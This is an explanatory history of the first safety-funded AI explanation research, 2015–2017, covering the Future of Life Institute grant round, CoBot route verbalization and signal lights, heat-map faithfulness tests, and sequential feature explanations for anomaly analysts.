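# Transparency for end users and transparency for overseers in the first safety-funded explanation research, 2015–2017

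## The 2015 grants and the people an explanation can serve

Transparency, in artificial intelligence, is the degree to which a given person can learn what they need to know about a system's workings or behaviour. Long before the present wave of machine learning, programs that proved theorems or solved constraint problems could list the rules behind a result. Research on transparency gained a new kind of sponsor in 2015, when a charity concerned with the long-term dangers of AI held a competition for research on keeping AI safe. A few of the winners proposed to study how a system could explain its actions, or how people could tell when it was about to fail. "Transparency" now covers at least two demands, that the people around a system should understand it and that somebody should be able to check whether it is safe. The questions here are which of these demands the early projects served,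 and how the researchers decided that an explanation was a good one.

### The grant round

The competition grew out of a January 2015 conference for researchers in Puerto Rico, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", held by the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit then run by volunteers. Elon Musk took part, and soon afterwards gave the institute $10 million for a research programme. CSER (2015), the Cambridge research centre on existential risk, which Musk advised, reported that most of the money would go to technical work and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

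The institute set aside about $6 million of the gift for a first round and invited proposals for individual projects and research centres. Nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, followed the review closely, and its staff read first-round applications with the help of Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers. By about May they had concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. A review panel met in late June to decide the allocations, and Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, which it judged enough to cover every proposal the panel ranked among the strongest. The extra money also made it easier to fund projects of different lengths, because Musk's donation had to be paid out at $2 million a year for three years, and the institute could hardly have spent all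 of it on its own if any project lasted only one or two years.

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute named 37 winning teams in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. It planned to give them about $7 million in total, with support for up to three years. *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a page the institute wrote later, puts the round at $6.5 million for 37 researchers. Some grants may have shrunk in between, since the July figure was for planned awards and the later one was for awards already made.

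The winners ranged from economists to specialists in autonomous weapons. Open Philanthropy wanted this breadth because it thought it was too early to know which lines of research would matter once AI became powerful enough to be dangerous. It named transparency among the directions it found especially promising, though "with low confidence". It also noted that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. It suggested that this may have been partly because strong applicants withdrew between rounds, perhaps put off by long applications and pressure to ask for small sums. Of the four grants that matter most here, only one had deep networks as its stated subject.

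### Four grants near the subject

Only four of the 37 projects dealt closely enough with explaining or inspecting AI systems to count here. Together they received $776,802, or 11 to 12 percent of the round depending on the total used. A single policy centre at Oxford and Cambridge received nearly twice as much.

Of the four, only Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made explanation the declared subject. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Manuela Veloso*, gives the title as "Explanations for Complex AI Systems" and the sum as $200,000. Veloso proposed that people should be able to question a robot about its actions or recommendations and then correct it. The answers would come from logs of what the robot had sensed and done, and she planned to test this on office robots and small four-rotor drones. She justified the work on the grounds that AI systems need to be safe and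 that people need to accept and trust them. These goals are different because people can come to trust an unsafe robot, so evidence of trust is not evidence of safety. Veloso's public summary contains no measure of safety or trust.

Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University also received $200,000, for "Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation". Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, reproduces the project's summary and technical abstract, and neither mentions explanation. Both concern "unknown unknowns", the objects and events that a system's designers never anticipated. Dietterich wanted algorithms that notice such things, act cautiously and ask people for help. The group did discuss explanation in talks during the grant's first year, including one on "explainable uncertainty".

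Percy Liang's project at Stanford was the largest of the four, at $255,160. According to *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016), the project, "Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness", aimed to build learning algorithms that cope with changed conditions, recover the process behind the data they learn from, and detect their own failures while running. Liang objected that existing methods can produce the right outputs without learning the underlying reason for them. In a later interview, Liang put more weight on interpreting complex models and hoped, among other things, to give end users explanations of decisions that affect them.

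Fuxin Li, also at Oregon State, received $121,642 for "Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong". *AI Researcher Fuxin Li* (Kumar, 2016) describes the aim as attaching a confidence estimate to each prediction of an image-recognising network. A robot's control software could use the estimate to avoid a risky movement. This is a sort of inspection, but the information goes first to another program, and the safeguard can work without a person understanding anything.

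It is harder to establish which papers the grants funded. The institute lists publications on its programme page and on the pages of individual grantees, but these lists include work the grants may not have funded. The programme page includes a technical report from 2013, two years before the grants. It also includes Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso's *Verbalization* (2016), the first of Veloso's papers on robots that narrate their journeys. *Verbalization* acknowledges only a United States Department of Defense contract. A companion paper from the same year, Perera and colleagues' *Dynamic Generation and Refinement of Robot Verbalization*, credits the institute with part of its funding, alongside the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and the same defence contract.

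The lists also omit relevant work. In his interview, Liang described influence functions, which trace a prediction back to the training examples behind it, but Kumar lists no paper on them. The dates can mislead too, since the profiles of Liang and Dietterich are dated September 2016 but contain interviews that refer to events of 2017 and 2018. Some of the relevant work came too early for the grants to have paid for it. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015), which Dietterich co-wrote, studies explanations for people who check alarms. It appeared early in 2015, months before the institute announced any awards.

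An acknowledgement in a paper is the best evidence that a grant supported it, though how much of the work the grant funded is usually unknown. A listing shows that the institute or the grantee associated the paper with the project. If a paper has neither, it is safer to describe it as work by a grantee than as work the grant produced.

### A robot arrives late

*Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017), a set of slides for a workshop on beneficial AI, lists questions that people might ask a robot, such as "Why are you late?" The robots, called CoBots, carry objects, deliver messages and escort visitors around a university office building. They have no hands, so they must ask a passer-by to press the elevator button.

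Even such a modest robot can be late for many reasons. A paper that Veloso attached to the slides covers two weeks in which one robot completed 140 tasks in a little over nine hours. The researchers divided that time into waiting for someone to help start the task, riding the elevator, driving, standing behind an obstacle, and waiting for someone to help finish. The scheduling software may also postpone a CoBot's delivery to an office if another CoBot has driven past and detected a closed door. Four kinds of people might ask Veloso's question, and what counts as a useful answer depends on who is asking.

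An *end user* is a person who uses, works beside or is affected by an AI system and has neither the duty nor the means to inspect how it works. Here the end user is the office worker whose parcel has not come. Rosenthal and colleagues used this example, along with that of someone walking beside the robot who wants to know its speed and the distance covered. The office worker wants to know what delayed the robot and perhaps whether it will happen again. Once they know, they can wait, fetch the parcel themselves, move the chair blocking the corridor, or ask for a different route next time. They cannot repair anything, and a long answer would mostly waste their time.

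An *analyst* examines cases that a system has flagged and decides which deserve action. Suppose monitoring software marks a dozen of the month's journeys as unusual, including the late delivery. The analyst wants to know what made this journey stand out, and whether the cause was a fault, somebody tampering with the robot, or a party in the atrium. They can dismiss the case or pass it on. In an office example from Siddiqui and colleagues, a computer user looks suspicious because of a burst of copying and printing that turns out to have an innocent cause. An analyst with too much data to read can also miss a real threat that the software has correctly flagged. So the explanation should lead the analyst quickly to the evidence that decides the case.

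A *developer* builds, tests or repairs a model and has access to its data and parameters. They would ask which component failed, for example whether the robot lost track of its position or planned a poor route. They can read the logs, reproduce the fault and change the code. Detail is useful to developers, and the CoBots provided some before the grants began. A robot that had waited too long for help would email its developers a completed template giving its location and the situation in which it had stalled.

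An *overseer* is the person or body responsible for deciding whether a system is safe to train, deploy or keep running. The developer may also be the overseer, as is often the case in university laboratories. A safety officer for the building, for example, would care little about one late parcel, but would want to know whether the same cause could leave a robot standing in a fire exit, how often it occurs, and whether the robot's reports about its own delays are accurate. The officer can confine the robots to one floor, demand more tests or switch them off. The office worker can reasonably accept the robot's account of a delay, but the safety officer needs an independent way to check it, because the account is itself an output of the machine being examined.

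This last worry is slight for a CoBot, because programmers wrote its sentence templates by hand and the logs are available for comparison. It is greater when training has shaped a system's behaviour in ways nobody wrote down. None of the four project summaries mentions a person or body with the power to stop a system. Two other grants in the round did deal with supervision, one through the judgement of a human operator and the other through AI agents that police other agents.

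A *description* is an account of what a system did, such as the late robot saying "I took the elevator to the seventh floor." An *explanation* is an account of why it produced an output or took an action, such as "I waited by the elevator because nobody was there to press the button." The description could be entirely true without telling the office worker why the robot was late. The distinction can blur in practice, because a sufficiently detailed description may let a listener work out the reason, but the listener then has to supply the explanation.

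The other distinction, which concerns explanations alone, is between faithfulness and plausibility. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output. *Plausibility* is the degree to which it convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful. Siddiqui and colleagues already wanted something close to faithfulness when they objected to methods that explain an anomaly without regard to the detector that flagged it. Such an explanation might point to something odd in the data but misstate why the detector flagged the anomaly.

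Suppose the robot reports a blocked hallway, but the scheduler actually postponed the delivery because another robot had found the office door closed. The report is unfaithful but plausible, since hallways do get blocked, and the office worker believes it. This does the office worker little harm, but a developer who believes the report will look for a fault in the obstacle sensors, which were working properly.

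## Robots that describe their journeys to the people around them

The CoBots spent much of their time out of sight of the people who had sent them. Only the log files recorded what a robot had perceived and done between two offices, and few people in the building could read them. Veloso wanted anyone to be able to ask a robot about its journey. In the interview that Kumar published on the grant page, she described the intended listener as "a random person who meets a robot" and hoped that explanations would make robots "more trustable". She thought trust would also come from people being able to question a robot and correct it. She mentioned developers, who might want a long account with details such as battery levels, but the project focused mainly on end users.

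### From a route to a sentence

The group's main method, which it called verbalization, describes a robot's route in English. In *Verbalization*, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso explain that the method needs a map, a route and a statement of how much the listener wants to know.

The robot's map consists of points and edges. A point p = (x, y, b, z) has two coordinates, a building and a floor. An edge e = ⟨p1, p2, d, t⟩ joins two points and records the distance d between them and the time t the robot takes to cover it. The researchers then labeled points as particular rooms, or as kitchens, bathrooms, elevators and stairs, and listed the points that lie in each corridor and on each bridge.

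A route plan consists of a starting point, a finishing point, an ordered list of waypoints and the edges that connect them. The planner also marks where the robot turns. This is already enough for a crude narration, in which the robot reports going straight for 8.5 metres, turning left, going straight for 24.9 metres, and so on. Such an account is correct, but a visitor might prefer to hear about corridors and kitchens. The method therefore has three settings:

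- *Abstraction* fixes the vocabulary. Level 1 uses the robot's own coordinates, Level 2 uses angles, distances and times, Level 3 uses left and right turns and straight stretches, and Level 4 uses the named landmarks.
- *Locality* fixes which part of the route to cover: all of it, one region (a building or a floor), or the surroundings of a single place.
- *Specificity* fixes how much to tell. A General Picture covers the whole route in one statement, a Summary has one statement per floor, and a Detailed Narrative covers every edge.

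Narrations can have four levels of abstraction and three levels on each of two other dimensions, which gives 36 combinations. A seven-line algorithm applies them. The paper's main example is a journey from Office 3201, on the third floor, to Office 7416, on the seventh, narrated for a researcher who wants landmarks, the whole route and full detail.

1. Read the three settings.
2. Choose the vocabulary. Level 4 calls for the list of rooms, corridors and bridges.
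3. Label the points of the route with that vocabulary.
4. Cut the route down to the part the listener cares about. Here the algorithm keeps all of it.
5. Divide what remains into segments. Neighbouring points with the same label merge, which leaves seven segments.
6. Fill in a sentence template for each segment.
7. Join the sentences with "then".

The researchers wrote the templates by hand. Some offer a choice of verbs, which the program picks at random to avoid repetition.

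| Segment | Template | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Office 3201 | I started from [start] | I started from office 3201 |
| 3200 corridor | I went through/took the [corridor or bridge] | I went through the 3200 corridor |
| Elevator | I took the elevator and went to the [floor] | I took the elevator and went to the seventh floor |
| Seventh-floor bridge | I went through/took the [corridor or bridge] | I took the 7th floor bridge |
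| Kitchen | I visited/passed the [room] | I passed the kitchen |
| 7400 corridor | I went through/took the [corridor or bridge] | I went through the 7400 corridor |
| Office 7416 | I reached [finish] | I reached office 7416 |

A person walking with the robot might only want to know how far they had traveled together on the seventh floor. The settings for that person are Level 2, the seventh-floor region and General Picture. The algorithm discards the third floor, merges everything else into one segment and adds up the distances and times. The whole narration is "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

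To test the method, the researchers generated 12 random routes that crossed several floors and 12 that stayed on one. They ran the algorithm on each route at all 36 settings and counted the words and numbers in the 864 narrations. Depending on the level of abstraction, Detailed Narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, Summaries 14 to 21, and General Pictures 10 to 18. The two shorter forms were similar in length because they are identical on single-floor routes, which were half of the total. Narrations at Level 4 contained almost no numbers, except for the office numbers in the detailed ones.

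The researchers concluded that they had succeeded in varying the narrations, and the counts support that. But the test used no human judges, so it does not show whether anyone would find a given narration useful or even choose it over the others. The paper relies on earlier research for its claim that different people want different accounts.

### A route without a reason

A narration made from templates is only as accurate as its inputs. If the algorithm reads the log of a completed journey, every sentence describes a stretch that the robot recorded. The kitchen appears only if the route contains a point that somebody labelled as a kitchen. However, the algorithm also accepts a plan for a journey, and the 2016 version did not distinguish between past and future tenses. A past-tense account generated from a plan would miss any detour the robot had to make. The 24 test routes were plans, so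 the test could not have revealed this error.

Even a perfect log would not include the planner's reason for choosing a route. Suppose one robot crosses the seventh-floor bridge because it is the shortest way, and another crosses it because a third robot has reported a blocked hallway elsewhere. CoBots do share such reports, and the scheduler replans around them. Both robots pass through the same points, so the algorithm receives the same input and produces the same words. The planner chose each route by comparing it with routes it rejected, and the algorithm never receives the rejected routes.

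In *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, a master's thesis supervised by Veloso and Rosenthal, Selvaraj (2017) made the same distinction between describing a journey and explaining it. A robot that reports arriving by Fifth Avenue has described its journey. To explain it, the robot would have to add a reason, such as "because it was the shortest path". Selvaraj thought that description makes a robot more transparent, but that a robot has to explain its actions before people can trust it.

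By this standard, verbalization does not quite answer the question about the late robot. The closest it comes is a Detailed Narrative at Level 2, which gives a time for every edge. An office worker who read all of it might notice that one short stretch took several minutes and guess that the robot had been waiting for someone to press a button.

### Asking for more or less detail

An office worker is unlikely to ask a robot for "Level 4", so Perera and colleagues wanted a robot to infer the right settings from an ordinary request and adjust them when the person asked for something different. They described this work in the companion paper, which Veloso attached to the workshop slides.

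They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants imagined that the robot had just arrived at their office. They wrote a request for one kind of account, read a sample answer from the robot, then wrote a request for the opposite kind, such as a brief version after a thorough one. Each person did this 12 times, which produced 2,400 requests. The instructions did not mention the three settings, but a prompt that asked how to make the robot "thoroughly recount its path" gave participants some of the vocabulary.

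The researchers knew which kind of account each prompt called for, so they could label the requests automatically. They used six labels, a high and a low value for each setting. The best of several simple text classifiers chose the right label for 73.37 percent of requests, compared with about 17 percent for random guessing. The researchers did not think the remaining errors mattered much, because a person who got the wrong kind of account could ask again.

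They then tried the system with seven people. This time they explained the three settings, showed each participant a randomly chosen narration and asked for a sentence that would change it in a particular direction. The robot produced a new narration, and the participant judged whether it matched expectations, almost matched or did not match. The classifier picked the intended label in 46 of the 84 exchanges, or 54.76 percent. Participants were satisfied with some of the narrations produced from a "wrong" label. One person who was supposed to ask for a shorter account instead asked about the whole path, got a longer account and was content with it.

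The paper gives an overall success rate of 64.28 percent. An exchange counted as a success if the classifier chose the intended label or the participant said the result matched, so the rate includes eight exchanges in which the participant said it did not match. By the participants' judgements alone, 40 of the 84 narrations (48 percent) matched and another 12 almost did.

All these figures measure whether the robot chose the length and focus that a person had in mind. The researchers did not test whether people understood the journey better afterwards. Participants also could not have judged whether the account was true, because the robot was their only source of information about where it had been.

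### Lights that show what a robot is doing

Speech and on-screen text reach only people close to the robot, and a spoken sentence is soon over. In *Mobile Service Robot State Revealing through Expressive Lights*, Baraka and Veloso therefore fitted a CoBot with a strip of coloured lights visible from down the corridor. Their acknowledgements include "FLT grant number 2015-143894", probably a misprint for the Future of Life Institute's grant. An earlier conference paper on part of the same work credits only the Department of Defense contract.

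The robot's software turns selected facts about its current state into animations on a light strip. Several of these facts can apply at once, so the researchers ranked them, and the strip leaves out those they considered less urgent. If an obstacle blocks the robot while it is escorting a visitor, the lights show the blockage, and if the robot stops at an elevator during the escort, they show that it needs help.

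To choose the animations, the researchers surveyed 38 people with a background in robotics, design or engineering, including eight CoBot developers. The participants watched videos of three situations and picked a pattern, a speed and a colour for each. The most popular choices were a slow, soft blue pulse for a robot waiting for help at an elevator, a red flash that comes on quickly and fades slowly for a blocked robot, and a bar that fills from the bottom for progress on an escort task. Soft blue won with only 39 percent of the votes and red with 53 percent. For the progress bar, most votes went to green on a red background, but once the robot was in use, the red confused people because they associated it with being blocked. The researchers changed the background to a faint dark blue, which also avoided a combination that many colour-blind people cannot distinguish.

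They then tested whether people without this background could understand the lights. Forty-two people watched nine videos of the robot, filmed from a distance, with no speech and nothing legible on the screen. A randomly chosen half saw the robot with its lights on, and the rest saw it with them off. After each video, they chose one of four explanations of what the robot was doing or why. In one scene, a CoBot swerves to avoid a person and stops in front of a plant, whose branch it treats as an obstacle. Participants who saw the lights answered 75.66 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 56.08 percent for the others. The benefit did not differ significantly between scenes, although the researchers had designed each light animation for only one of the three scenes in which it appeared.

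This is stronger evidence than the dialogue study offers, because each question had a right answer that did not depend on the participant's opinion. The lights also came closer to an explanation than the narrations did. Someone who sees a stationary robot flashing red can learn why it has stopped, and the signal comes from the same state information the robot uses to do its job. The lights had only a few signals, though, and the researchers wrote both the right and wrong answers.

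The results on trust were weaker. Participants rated their agreement with a statement that they would trust robots less after watching the videos. Those who had seen the lights disagreed more strongly, averaging 4.29 on a five-point scale against 3.52. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted CoBot or robots in general, or in how confident they were of their answers. Baraka and Veloso cautioned that watching a video is different from dealing with a robot, especially where trust is concerned, and whether stated trust is a good measure at all is a separate problem.

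The last experiment measured whether passers-by helped a CoBot more often when its lights were on. The researchers parked the robot by an elevator with a request on its screen for someone to press the button, and an observer sitting nearby recorded whether people did. They tested ten people per condition on each of three floors. With the lights on, 17 of 30 people pressed the button (56.7 percent), compared with 7 of 30 (23.3 percent) with the lights off. Most of the difference came from two floors; on the other, four people helped with the lights on and three with them off.

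Baraka and Veloso attributed the rise in helpfulness to both the meaning of the animation and its power to catch the eye, but the experiment cannot separate the two. The screen showed the same request in both conditions, so the lights may only have drawn people's attention to it, and meaningless flashing might have worked as well. This hardly matters for a robot that just needs help with an elevator, but a rise in helpfulness is not by itself evidence that people understood the robot better.

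### Checking a heat map against the classifier

Verbalization depended on people labelling the map, which would be slow work in a large or unfamiliar building. Selvaraj proposed having programs do some of the labelling, and started with recognising which floor a CoBot has reached when it leaves the elevator. A neural network trained on three photographs of each of six floors correctly classified every image in a separate test set. However, all the pictures were taken at similar times of day, and the study ignored the effect of people moving about.

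With this network, the robot acquired a component whose rules nobody had written down. A log can show that the network answered "floor 3", but it contains no reason. Selvaraj turned to heat maps, which score each pixel of an image by its importance to a classification. Different methods produce different maps, and researchers often compared them by asking people which they preferred. Selvaraj objected that such studies do not establish whether the highlighted pixels matter to the network. So the thesis tests the maps on the classifier itself:

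1. Take the highest-scoring pixels on the heat map, either the top 5 percent or the top 25 percent.
2. Blur the original photograph or black it out, so that the classifier loses confidence in its answer. This is the base image.
3. Put the chosen pixels back, unaltered, to make a hybrid image.
4. Measure how much of the lost confidence returns.

Selvaraj called the result the Simple Confidence Gain, or SCG. If p is the classifier's confidence in the correct class, then

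SCG = (p_hybrid − p_base) / (p_original − p_base)

Suppose that confidence is 0.9 for the original photograph, 0.1 after blurring and 0.5 once the chosen pixels are restored. The SCG is then 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, because the pixels recovered half of the confidence lost to blurring. A second measure, the Concise Confidence Gain, enlarges the chosen region until the classifier gives the right answer, then computes the same ratio and divides it by the fraction of the image that the region covers. A heat map therefore scores higher if it finds a small region that is enough for a correct classification.

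The thesis compares three methods. One covers patches of the image and records how far confidence falls. Another calculates how sensitive the classification is to each pixel. The third, C-MWP, works backwards through the network to find the neurons that contributed more to the chosen class than to the alternatives. Selvaraj tested them on the floor photographs and on 200 images from Places365, a public collection of scenes, and C-MWP performed best in most comparisons. On the floor photographs, with a quarter of the pixels restored over a blurred background, it scored 0.71, compared with 0.61 for the best version of the sensitivity method and 0.43 for the best version of the patch method.

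There are two reasons to treat the scores with care. First, Selvaraj left out cases in which blurring had raised the classifier's confidence, and apparently also those in which restoring the chosen pixels had lowered it. A heat map has failed if its "important" pixels make the classifier less confident, so leaving out such cases would inflate every method's score. Second, a sharp patch on a blurred photograph is unlike anything the network saw in training, a problem that general tests of faithfulness share. Still, this tested whether an explanation matched the system, in a project that was mostly about what people wanted to hear. The thesis names no funder, so it is best described as work by a grantee's student.

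Selvaraj's last step was to put the heat maps into words. A second network, an object detector, named the objects in the important regions, and a template turned the list into a sentence. The robot might report that it was on floor 6 because it saw a pot and a sofa at the bottom right. The faithfulness of this explanation is doubtful, because it names what the detector found in a region that mattered to the floor classifier. The classifier may have responded to the colour of the wall behind the sofa instead. The explanations are also limited by the detector's vocabulary. In one photograph, the overlap between two heat maps picked out a glass door, which Selvaraj agreed was the most distinctive thing in view, but the object lists for the six floors include chairs, pots and people, and no doors. Selvaraj did not test these sentences on people or apply the confidence test to the objects they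 name.

### The promise of "internal state"

Veloso had promised in her proposal transparency about a system's "representations, interpretations, choices, and decisions, in summary, their internal state", and the research delivered parts of this. A Level 1 narration gives the coordinates that the robot uses to represent its position. In the dialogue system's demonstration, a person got these coordinates after asking the robot to rephrase its account in terms of what it had computed. The lights show whether the robot is blocked, waiting or making progress. The heat maps give some evidence of how one network interprets a photograph.

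The largest gap is that none of this work lets a person ask why the planner preferred one route to another. In the interview, Veloso spoke of asking robots "why they made some choices" as something for the future, and said that the team was still working on the question of routes. The proposal also promised to deal with uncertainty about the robot's surroundings. A CoBot's navigation software estimates the robot's position from probabilities, but the templates present that position as fact. People could revise the robot's account of a journey, but they could not yet tell it in plain language to take a different route next time. Kumar described that kind of feedback as the next step.

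The technical abstract predicted that explanations would increase understanding and safety. The lights study measured understanding and found a clear improvement. None of the studies measured safety. An overseer deciding whether to keep the robots running would have learned little from the studies about how often the robots failed or whether their explanations could be wrong.

### Narration by language model

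Later systems have replaced the templates with large language models, which can describe much more than a route. In *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) built a narrator called RONAR for a one-armed household robot and cited *Verbalization* as a forerunner. RONAR picks out key moments from the robot's data and summarises the robot's surroundings, the state of its body and its progress through the task. A language model then writes the narration in one of three modes. Alert mode mentions only what needs attention, info mode gives a short account without figures, and debug mode includes everything.

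The researchers tested RONAR on 70 recorded attempts at chores such as putting a cup in the sink. These included 76 failures, and experts labelled when each one happened, why, and how to recover. RONAR's summaries led to correct explanations of failures more often than those of REFLECT, an earlier system, by around 11 percent. Twenty-four people took part in two further studies. In one, they rated narrations for naturalness, informativeness, coherence and overall quality. RONAR averaged 4.50 out of 5 overall, against 4.13 for the runner-up, but none of the scales directly measured whether a narration was true. In the other study, participants had to find and explain failures themselves. With RONAR's narrations they took much less time than with video alone and were about as accurate. Adding raw sensor readings to the video did not improve their accuracy. The tests covered one robot in one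 home, and the researchers noted that some failures were easy for people to spot anyway.

A language model can also misdescribe a robot's past when the record is correct. In *Learning to Forget*, Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid robot answer questions about its past from a memory that discards old details, and scored the answers as correct, partly correct or wrong. In most of the failures, the information was still in memory but the model had not retrieved it. By contrast, CoBot's templates could be wrong about a journey only if the log, the plan or the map was wrong.

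## Helping an analyst decide whether an alarm is real

Siddiqui and colleagues at Oregon State University designed explanations for analysts who must decide whether an alarm is real. An analyst who misjudges an alarm can let an intruder go or put an innocent person under investigation, whereas little depended on what a CoBot told its listeners about a journey.

The researchers distinguished *outliers*, which differ statistically from most of the data, from *anomalies*, which a different process produced, such as an intruder using an employee's account. Analysts are looking for anomalies, but detectors find outliers, and many of those are innocent, like the burst of copying and printing in the researchers' office example. An analyst therefore has to check them.

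The researchers wanted overloaded analysts to dismiss fewer of the real threats that set off an alarm. Only a better detector can catch threats that never set one off. The researchers' method, the *sequential feature explanation*, ranks the features (measurements) of a flagged case by how much they contributed to the alarm, then reveals them in that order, one at a time, until the analyst is sure whether the alarm is real.

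### Choosing which feature to show first

The researchers designed the method for *density-based detectors*, which learn a function f from the data that is high where cases are common and low where they are rare. Because nearly all the data are normal, f describes normal behaviour, and the detector puts the cases with the lowest f(x) at the top of its list. In the experiments, f was the average of up to 45 Gaussian mixtures, each representing the data as three to five overlapping bell-shaped clusters.

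To explain an alarm, a program also has to compute f for part of a case. If S is a set of features, f(x_S) is the density of the case's values on those features alone, whatever its other values are. Statisticians call this a marginal density. The researchers used it to order the features in four ways:

- *Sequential marginal* starts with the feature whose value is rarest, then keeps adding the feature that makes the whole combination rarest. At each step it picks e_i = arg min_j f(x_E, x_j), where E is the set of features already chosen and j is any other feature.
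- *Independent marginal* sorts the features by f(x_j), lowest first, and ignores combinations.
- *Independent dropout* leaves out one feature at a time and checks how much more normal the case looks. Each feature scores f(x_−j) − f(x), where x_−j is the case without feature j, and the highest score comes first.
- *Sequential dropout* removes features one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal leaves the most normal-looking case: e_i = arg max_j f(x_−E−j).

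Suppose many employees print heavily and many work at night, but almost nobody does both. Neither feature is unusual by itself, so independent marginal would rank both low. Sequential marginal does better once it has selected one of them, because it then adds the feature that makes the combination rarest. It can still select the wrong feature first, and it never replaces a feature it has selected.

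In the journal version of the paper, Siddiqui and colleagues defined an ideal order, using the detector's density as a stand-in for the analyst's beliefs. They proved that finding this order is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. They also added a branch-and-bound search, which explores many orders and discards those that cannot beat the best one found so far.

### Counting features until the analyst is sure

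The researchers compared the methods by how much an analyst would have to read. The *minimum feature prefix* of an explanation is the smallest number of features, taken in the given order, that lets the analyst recognise an anomaly. A lower number is better, assuming that every extra feature takes more effort to read.

The researchers modelled the analyst as a function that takes the features revealed so far and returns the probability that the case is normal. The analyst recognises an anomaly once this probability falls to or below a threshold. The researchers had no obvious way to decide how sure an analyst should be, so they averaged the number of features needed over thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

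Suppose the probability of "normal" falls to 0.6 after one feature, 0.25 after two and 0.08 after three. With a threshold of 0.3, the analyst needs two features. With a threshold of 0.2 or 0.1, the analyst needs three, because 0.25 is still too high. The average across the three thresholds is (2 + 3 + 3)/3, or about 2.67.

The researchers used simulated analysts instead of people. In his talk *Issues Concerning AI Transparency*, Dietterich (2016) noted that studies with people are expensive and asked about "cheaper proxies", one of which the group had already built. The simulated analysts were random forests of 500 decision trees each, trained on labelled examples to tell anomalies from normal cases. A forest trained on all the features cannot easily judge a case from only two of them, so the researchers trained a separate forest for every combination of features, which meant 1,023 forests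 for a data set with ten features.

The cases came from seven public data sets on subjects such as wine, concrete and yeast, with between 3 and 11 features. The researchers used 10,400 benchmarks that an earlier project had made from these data by treating some kinds of example as anomalies and mixing them with the rest in varying proportions. For each benchmark, they computed explanations for the true anomalies that the detector had ranked in its top 10 percent.

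They also set two standards for comparison. The lower was a random order of features, and the upper was an oracle that queried the simulated analyst directly and, for each number of features, picked the combination that made the case look least normal to that analyst.

All four methods beat the random order, often by a wide margin. The marginal methods were never significantly worse than the dropout methods and were significantly better on four of the seven data sets. On one of these, the space shuttle data set, dropout did little better than chance. The researchers thought dropout gave too weak a signal at the start, when the choice matters most. This makes sense if several features are abnormal at once, because removing any one leaves a case that still looks strange.

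Sequential marginal takes combinations of features into account, but it scored nearly the same as independent marginal. The oracle usually needed only about one feature, so most of these anomalies could probably be identified from a single value. That makes the benchmarks a poor test of the night-time printing problem.

The researchers then used about 620,000 web connections, including some 4,000 intrusions, from a standard collection of network records. The 41 features allowed too many combinations to train a forest for each, so they trained about 7,500 forests as needed. With both marginal methods, the simulated analyst needed about one feature on average, the lowest possible score. This was a favourable case, though, because the detector had already ranked every intrusion very close to the top, and the simulated analyst had learned to recognise intrusions from labelled examples, which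 a human analyst would not have for a new kind of attack.

### What a low count rewards

The researchers computed the measure only on true anomalies, which is a serious gap because most of what an analyst sees may be false alarms. The program also produces explanations for false alarms, and it starts with the features that make a case look most suspicious. For the employee with the printing job, it would show the printing first. Evidence of innocence might appear late, or might not be in the data at all.

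The simulated analyst also cannot reach a verdict of "innocent". Its only threshold is for recognising an anomaly, and the count stops the first time the probability reaches that threshold, even if the next feature would have raised the probability again. This does no harm when the anomaly is real, but on a false alarm it would make a passing suspicion the final verdict.

Suppose a detector flags 100 people, of whom 10 are intruders. Without explanations, an analyst catches 6 of the intruders and accuses 9 of the 90 innocent people. With explanations, the analyst catches 9 intruders but accuses 18 innocent people. The minimum feature prefix could improve here because it does not count the 9 extra accusations. The experiments give no reason to think the explanations had this effect, but they could not have detected it.

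Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that the method may not help analysts clear normal cases any faster. They listed "anomaly exoneration" as future work in slides for a 2016 colloquium, and wrote in the journal version that false positives would need a separate study. An explanation for exoneration would have to show the analyst when further features are unlikely to raise more suspicion.

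Another problem is that the oracle got the best score by finding out what would convince the analyst, without examining the detector. The measure therefore rewards plausibility, though only when the plausible conclusion is also true. An explanation could score perfectly while misstating why the alarm went off. That wouldn't matter to an analyst who only wants to catch intruders, but it would mislead anyone trying to judge the detector.

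The researchers insisted on consulting the detector, and their own methods did so. These methods derive every order from the detector's density function, so a different detector would generally produce a different explanation. If the detector flagged a real intruder for an irrelevant reason, the explanation should put that reason first, even though it will not help the analyst. In the journal version, the researchers defended this by arguing that the explanation is about the detector's "reasoning", whether the detector is good or bad. They had no separate test of whether the explanations matched that reasoning.

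When the researchers replaced the detector's density with the simulated analyst's probabilities, sequential marginal almost matched the oracle on all but one data set. Most of its earlier shortfall therefore came from the mismatch between the detector's density and the analyst's probabilities, not from the way the method ordered features.

The branch-and-bound search found orders that were close to ideal by the detector's density, but it never beat the best of the simpler methods with the simulated analyst, and on two data sets it did significantly worse. The researchers suspected that searching harder had magnified the disagreement between the detector and the simulated analyst. If so, an explanation that fits the detector better can be less useful to the analyst.

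### What the grant added

The February 2015 preprint on sequential feature explanations predates Dietterich's grant and already contains the four methods, the simulated analyst and the main experiments. The journal version, submitted in December 2016, adds the proof of hardness, the branch-and-bound search and two data sets with more features. Its acknowledgements credit the Future of Life Institute and DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, so the grant may have paid for some of the additions.

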